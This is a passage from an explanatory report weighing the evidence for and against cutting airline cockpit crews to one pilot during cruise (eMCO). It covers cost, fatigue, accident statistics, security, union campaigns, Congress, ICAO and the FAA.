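| 1 | $1.5 million | None | Never |
| 3 | $0.5 million | $1 million | 0.7% |
| 10 | $0.15 million | $1.35 million | 8.6% |

Increasing the number of aircraft per ground pilot from three to ten adds $350,000 to the saving but makes clashes about twelve times as common. A regulator could therefore limit each ground pilot to a few aircraft, and airlines would still get two-thirds of the saving.

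eMCO needs no ground pilots. Its saving would come from carrying fewer relief pilots, which also requires regulators to allow longer duty days.

### Pilot shortages and tired crews

After the COVID-19 pandemic, US airlines struggled to fill pilot vacancies. The larger ones hired from regional airlines, which contributed to cuts in regional services, according to *Aviation Workforce* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. This is good evidence of a shortage at the time, but it gives little support to eMCO, because many regional flights are too short for a solo cruise of two hours or more. eMCO would mainly help regional airlines indirectly, by reducing the number of pilots that long-haul airlines hire away. GAO suggested that the FAA set timelines for its training initiatives.

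IATA, the airlines' association, has proposed a different way to ease a pilot shortage, by raising the age limit to 67 on flights with more than one pilot, provided another pilot is under 65. ICAO's *Report of the Technical Commission on Agenda Item 24* (2025) records that the commission found the medical science inconclusive and supported more work. Because IATA's plan relies on the second pilot as a safeguard, an airline could not easily combine it with single-pilot flight.

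The unions also point out that junior pilots learn by flying beside experienced ones. An airline that flew with one pilot would need another way to train future captains, and the cost would reduce what it saved on crew.

Airbus also makes a safety argument. Francis (2025) reported in *RCO Update* that Dave Semanchik, an ALPA lawyer, told his union's board that Airbus presents a one-pilot A350 as a remedy for tired crews in some parts of the world. Semanchik argued that those countries should have better rest rules. The federations add that few airlines worldwide have formal systems for managing fatigue, so many of the airlines that most need a remedy could not show whether eMCO worked. In EASA's simulator study, most of the captains who flew alone reported high fatigue. The extra rest under eMCO may help a crew overall, but nobody has shown that it does.

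### Crew errors and crew saves

Supporters of automation often cite the claim that human error is a factor in 80 per cent of aviation accidents. William Kaliardos of the FAA, whose 2022 article ALPA quotes at length, called it "illogical" to conclude that automation would eliminate most of those errors. Automatic systems fail in their own ways, and many accidents begin when pilots struggle to understand such a failure. He also argued that replacing a person often moves the error elsewhere, sometimes to a place where it does more harm.

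The share of accidents that involve crew error is a poor measure of how well crews perform. In the 1981 task force's figures for US jets, crew-related accidents made up about half of accidents for two-person crews and just over a quarter for three-person crews. Yet the two groups had similar rates of crew-related accidents per departure, and the shares differed mainly because three-person crews had more accidents of other kinds.

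A fair comparison must also count the failures that crews caught. ALPA estimates that pilots deal with a malfunction on 20 per cent of normal flights, and that about 50 million such events have ended without an accident. It also estimates that 99.9994 per cent of these events end safely, which implies about 300 accidents. ALPA takes the 20 per cent from observations of airline flights but cites no published study for its other two estimates.

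Many of the 50 million malfunctions would probably have done no harm if nobody had acted, so they can't all be counted as averted accidents. Still, even if automation that replaced crews prevented all 300 of those accidents, it would make flying safer only if it failed in fewer than one in 167,000 of the malfunctions that crews now handle.

The standard for a lone pilot is similarly demanding. If working alone caused one more accident in every 100,000 malfunctions, the total would rise from 300 to 800. No simulator experiment with a few dozen crews could detect a change that small. Past records cannot show whether a lone pilot meets the standard either, because, as ALPA conceded in 2019, nobody had done a comprehensive review of the accidents that pilots prevent.

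Experiments can still show how performance changes. In NASA's work with the FAA, pilots whose workload exceeded a certain limit dropped tasks and made mistakes, ALPA reported. Two-person crews used checklists more consistently than lone pilots. When one pilot was resting, the other often delayed a checklist until the first returned. That delay would matter little for a slow leak, but a lone pilot would need to start the checklist for an engine fire at once. In other NASA simulations, pilots in separate rooms were confused about who was doing what far more often than pilots sitting together. This counts against using a pilot on the ground as a direct substitute for one in the cockpit.

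#### The best count of saves

The second pilot's contribution is easiest to count when the other pilot is incapacitated, because it is obvious. The 1981 task force counted 84 such cases on US airlines, the NTSB counted 51 from the 1980s, and an FAA study that ALPA cites found 39 from 1993 to 1998. Allowing for some overlap in 1980, the total is about 170. None of these incapacitations led to a fatal accident, which implies with 95 per cent confidence that the remaining crew fails in fewer than about 2 per cent of such cases.

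The cases of pilot illness occurred about five times a year. If all those flights had had a single pilot and no automatic landing system, US airlines could have lost up to about five aircraft a year to this cause. The real number would be lower, since some of the sick pilots could still have landed.

ALPA contrasts this record with the deaths on single-pilot charter and commuter flights. The comparison overstates the value of a second pilot, because airline pilots also trained more regularly and flew larger aircraft that could fly above much of the bad weather.

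### What the second pilot contributes

Much of the unions' case concerns judgement. ALPA says that only one flight in ten follows the plan that the crew first enters in the flight computer. That shows how often plans change, but changing a plan is often routine work that one pilot with good equipment could do. ALPA's examples of emergencies are more persuasive, though they do not all bear on the same proposal:

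| Flight | What happened | Phase of flight | Two pilots at the controls under eMCO? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Airways 5390 (1990) | The captain was blown partly out of a cockpit window, and the first officer landed | Climb | Yes |
| US Airways 1549 (2009) | Birds disabled both engines, and the crew landed on the Hudson River | Just after take-off | Yes |
| Southwest 1380 (2018) | An engine broke apart, and one pilot flew while the other did most other tasks | End of the climb | Probably |
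| United 232 (1989) | An engine failure cut the hydraulic lines that moved the flight controls | Cruise | No, if one was resting |
| Air Transat 236 (2001) | A fuel leak stopped both engines, and the crew glided to the Azores | Cruise | No, if one was resting |

The first three cases are strong evidence against flying an airliner alone from take-off to landing, but under eMCO both pilots would have been in their seats. United 232 had four people working on the problem, including an instructor who happened to be on board, so it supports a larger crew than airlines carry today. On the Air Transat flight, two pilots did not at first treat the abnormal readings as an emergency, and the engines stopped more than an hour after the leak began. A lone pilot would have had time to wake a colleague, but would first have had to recognise the problem.

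ALPA also argued in 2024 that equipment could not match a pilot's judgement without human-level AI, which the union expected to take several more decades. AI has advanced much faster than that, so the unions should not rely on the forecast. Their stronger argument is that nobody has shown how to prove such a system reliable enough for the work.

#### Security

A single pilot is less able to fight off an attacker who gets into the cockpit, and has to stop managing the flight to deal with a disturbance. A pilot may also crash the aircraft deliberately, as the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 did in 2015 after locking the captain out, killing everyone on board. Senator Maria Cantwell cited the case when she questioned Bedford before he became FAA administrator.

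The Germanwings crash raises a serious objection to eMCO, which would leave one pilot alone for hours on every long flight. Airlines could put a cabin crew member in the cockpit, but that person might not recognise a dangerous control input in time. Letting the resting pilot override the door lock would help against a suicidal colleague, but would also give a hijacker a way in.

#### Cyber attacks

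A link that lets someone on the ground fly an aircraft also gives an attacker a possible way to take control. ALPA points out that a switch to disconnect the link would solve this only while the pilot was healthy. If a pilot disconnected the link and then became incapacitated, no one on the ground could take over. This is a good argument against relying on remote control as the only backup.

ALPA's 2019 claim that encryption often delays signals by seconds is much weaker, since modern encryption takes a tiny fraction of a second and most of the delay comes from distance and the network. The whole objection applies less to eMCO, because the backup pilot is on board.

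### The low accident rate

ALPA counts seven fatal accidents in 31 million scheduled airline flights worldwide in 2022, or about one in 4.4 million. All those airlines flew under rules that require two pilots, so the record shows that the present system works very well, but it doesn't show how much the second pilot contributed compared with better engines, training and air traffic control.

Fatal airliner accidents are so rare that it is hard to prove one-pilot airliners would be as safe as today's. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that their fatal accident rate was no higher would take about 13 million flights without a fatal accident, or five months of the world's traffic. No regulator could allow a trial on that scale before knowing that it was safe, so the evidence has to come mainly from analysis and simulation.

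The safety record has also worsened in North America. Jason Ambrosi, ALPA's president, argued for better warning equipment before a Senate committee in 2026, citing the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington and the March 2026 collision between an airliner and a fire truck at LaGuardia Airport. Both accidents were fatal, but neither shows whether one pilot would be enough.

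### Does approval delay safety equipment?

The Washington collision also tests the claim that certification keeps useful equipment out of cockpits. ALPA (2026) said that the technology that could have prevented both accidents was "readily available right now". One such system shows pilots the positions that other aircraft broadcast. The NTSB recommended in 2008 that the FAA require it in controlled airspace, and in June 2025 senators were still introducing a bill to require it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025). The main obstacle in this case was that airlines did not have to install the system, and faster approval would not change that.

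New altimeters could also take a long time to approve. Cantwell said that if the government sold radio frequencies next to those used by aircraft altimeters, an industry committee would first have to finish a standard for new altimeters, which she did not expect before 2027. The FAA would then certify the altimeters, and manufacturers would fit them across the fleet. Each step has to wait for the one before, so finishing the standard faster would bring safer equipment sooner.

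The European Cockpit Association asks why manufacturers don't put the equipment they want for eMCO into two-pilot cockpits now, if it is as good as they say. The reason is probably cost, since an airline may pay for an expensive system only if it also saves on salaries. This counts in favor of eMCO, but regulators could get the same safety benefit by requiring the best of the equipment on two-pilot aircraft.

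### A number of pilots or a level of safety

Critics of the present rules want regulators to set the required result and let applicants choose how to reach it. At ICAO's 2025 Assembly, Kazakhstan called for flexible certification and for airworthiness rules that keep pace with AI-driven systems. The assembly's Technical Commission referred the proposal to expert groups. In the US, the travel writer Gary Leff criticised a policy of "two pilots forever" in View from the Wing's *Must-Pass Shutdown Funding Bill Sneaks In Airline Policy Changes* and argued that regulators should follow the safety data instead.

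That is a reasonable aim, but such a rule needs a way to measure the result, and EASA's researchers found no agreed measure of what a second pilot adds by checking the first. A fixed number of pilots is also much easier to enforce because an inspector can count them. The Citation exemptions instead depended on training and checks that the FAA failed to police for years.

### The two-pilot campaign and Congress

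ALPA, IFALPA and the European Cockpit Association launched the Safety Starts with 2 campaign in 2023, together with the pilot groups of the three big airline alliances. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined, bringing in cabin crew, engineers, ground staff and air traffic controllers, according to ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. ITF's member unions, which represent nearly 16.5 million workers, had voted in October 2024 to oppose eMCO and any later crew cuts. Sara Nelson, chair of ITF's aviation section, argued that "one pilot means no backup".

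In a 2022 Ipsos poll of just over 1,000 Americans, which ALPA cites, 53 per cent said they would be uncomfortable flying with a single pilot, and 80 per cent said they would be uncomfortable with remote piloting.

The unions have had more success in Congress. In 2018 the House passed a provision to fund research on single-pilot cargo aircraft. ALPA's members and supporters sent Congress more than 5,000 messages in 48 hours, Freeze reported, and the final law left the provision out.

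In July 2025, senators led by Democrat Tammy Duckworth and Republican Tim Sheehy wrote to the transport secretary about eMCO (People's World, *Airline pilots outraged over one-pilot proposal*). According to ALPA (2025), they wanted the FAA to oppose eMCO at ICAO, press European regulators on standards and keep a minimum of two pilots. Thirty-five senators signed the letter. A similar House letter drew more than 150 signatures at first, according to the Office of Congressman John Garamendi, and 190 members eventually signed letters on the subject. The letters show broad support for this position in both parties, but they are not binding.

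Congress went a little further in early 2026, when the House approved the year's transport funding by 217 votes to 214. AVweb's *House Approves DOT Funding Bill With $22.2B For FAA* described the package as directing the FAA to maintain two pilots on commercial flights. ALPA (2026) said the package required two "fully rested" pilots at all times.

The instruction Leff quotes is narrower. It states that the money "shall not support reductions in flight deck crew" at airlines, and does not mention rest. It appears in the explanatory statement accompanying the bill, not in the law itself, and covered funding only up to 30 September 2026. Agencies usually follow such statements because Congress sets their next budget.

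Leff argued that the wording would stop the FAA from studying safer ways to organise a cockpit. That reading seems too broad, since the agency could still study automation for two-pilot crews. But the instruction could discourage the FAA from working out how to test a one-pilot airliner, and without that research neither side's safety claims would be properly tested.

### ICAO and the FAA

ICAO sets the international standards that national rules largely follow. At its 2022 Assembly, EASA proposed starting work on eMCO and single-pilot flight, while Costa Rica and IFALPA objected that the idea was immature and lacked evidence. The Assembly neither approved nor rejected the work. A year later, an IFALPA representative said the work had moved to the bottom of the priority list.

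The unions prepared for another dispute at the 2025 Assembly, but no supporter of eMCO submitted a working paper. Ambrosi credited the unions' preparation. EASA's study, published earlier that year, is at least as likely a reason, since it found that nobody could yet demonstrate equivalent safety. EASA has also shifted part of its rulemaking from eMCO to "smart cockpits", according to Francis. The Technical Commission noted the three federations' paper without endorsing or rejecting it. ALPA's *Multiplying Engagement* (2026) reported that discussions at ICAO were continuing in May 2026.

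The FAA's public position has softened. In 2024 its administrator, Mike Whitaker, said the agency had no intention of allowing reduced crews (Broderick, *FAA Chief Reiterates Agency’s Stance Against Reduced-Crew Operations*). His successor, Bedford, had signalled some openness to single-pilot airliners in a 2019 speech. When Cantwell asked him in June 2025 to commit to opposing them, he replied that he had reached no policy conclusion and would want strong safety data and public acceptance first. He said he was "not aware of anything even remotely close to this sort of technology" reaching the market in the next five to ten years.

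Bedford's answer leaves the FAA free to consider an application, which is right for a regulator that has not yet seen the evidence. The two-pilot minimum for airlines is an FAA regulation, so the agency could propose changing it without a new law.
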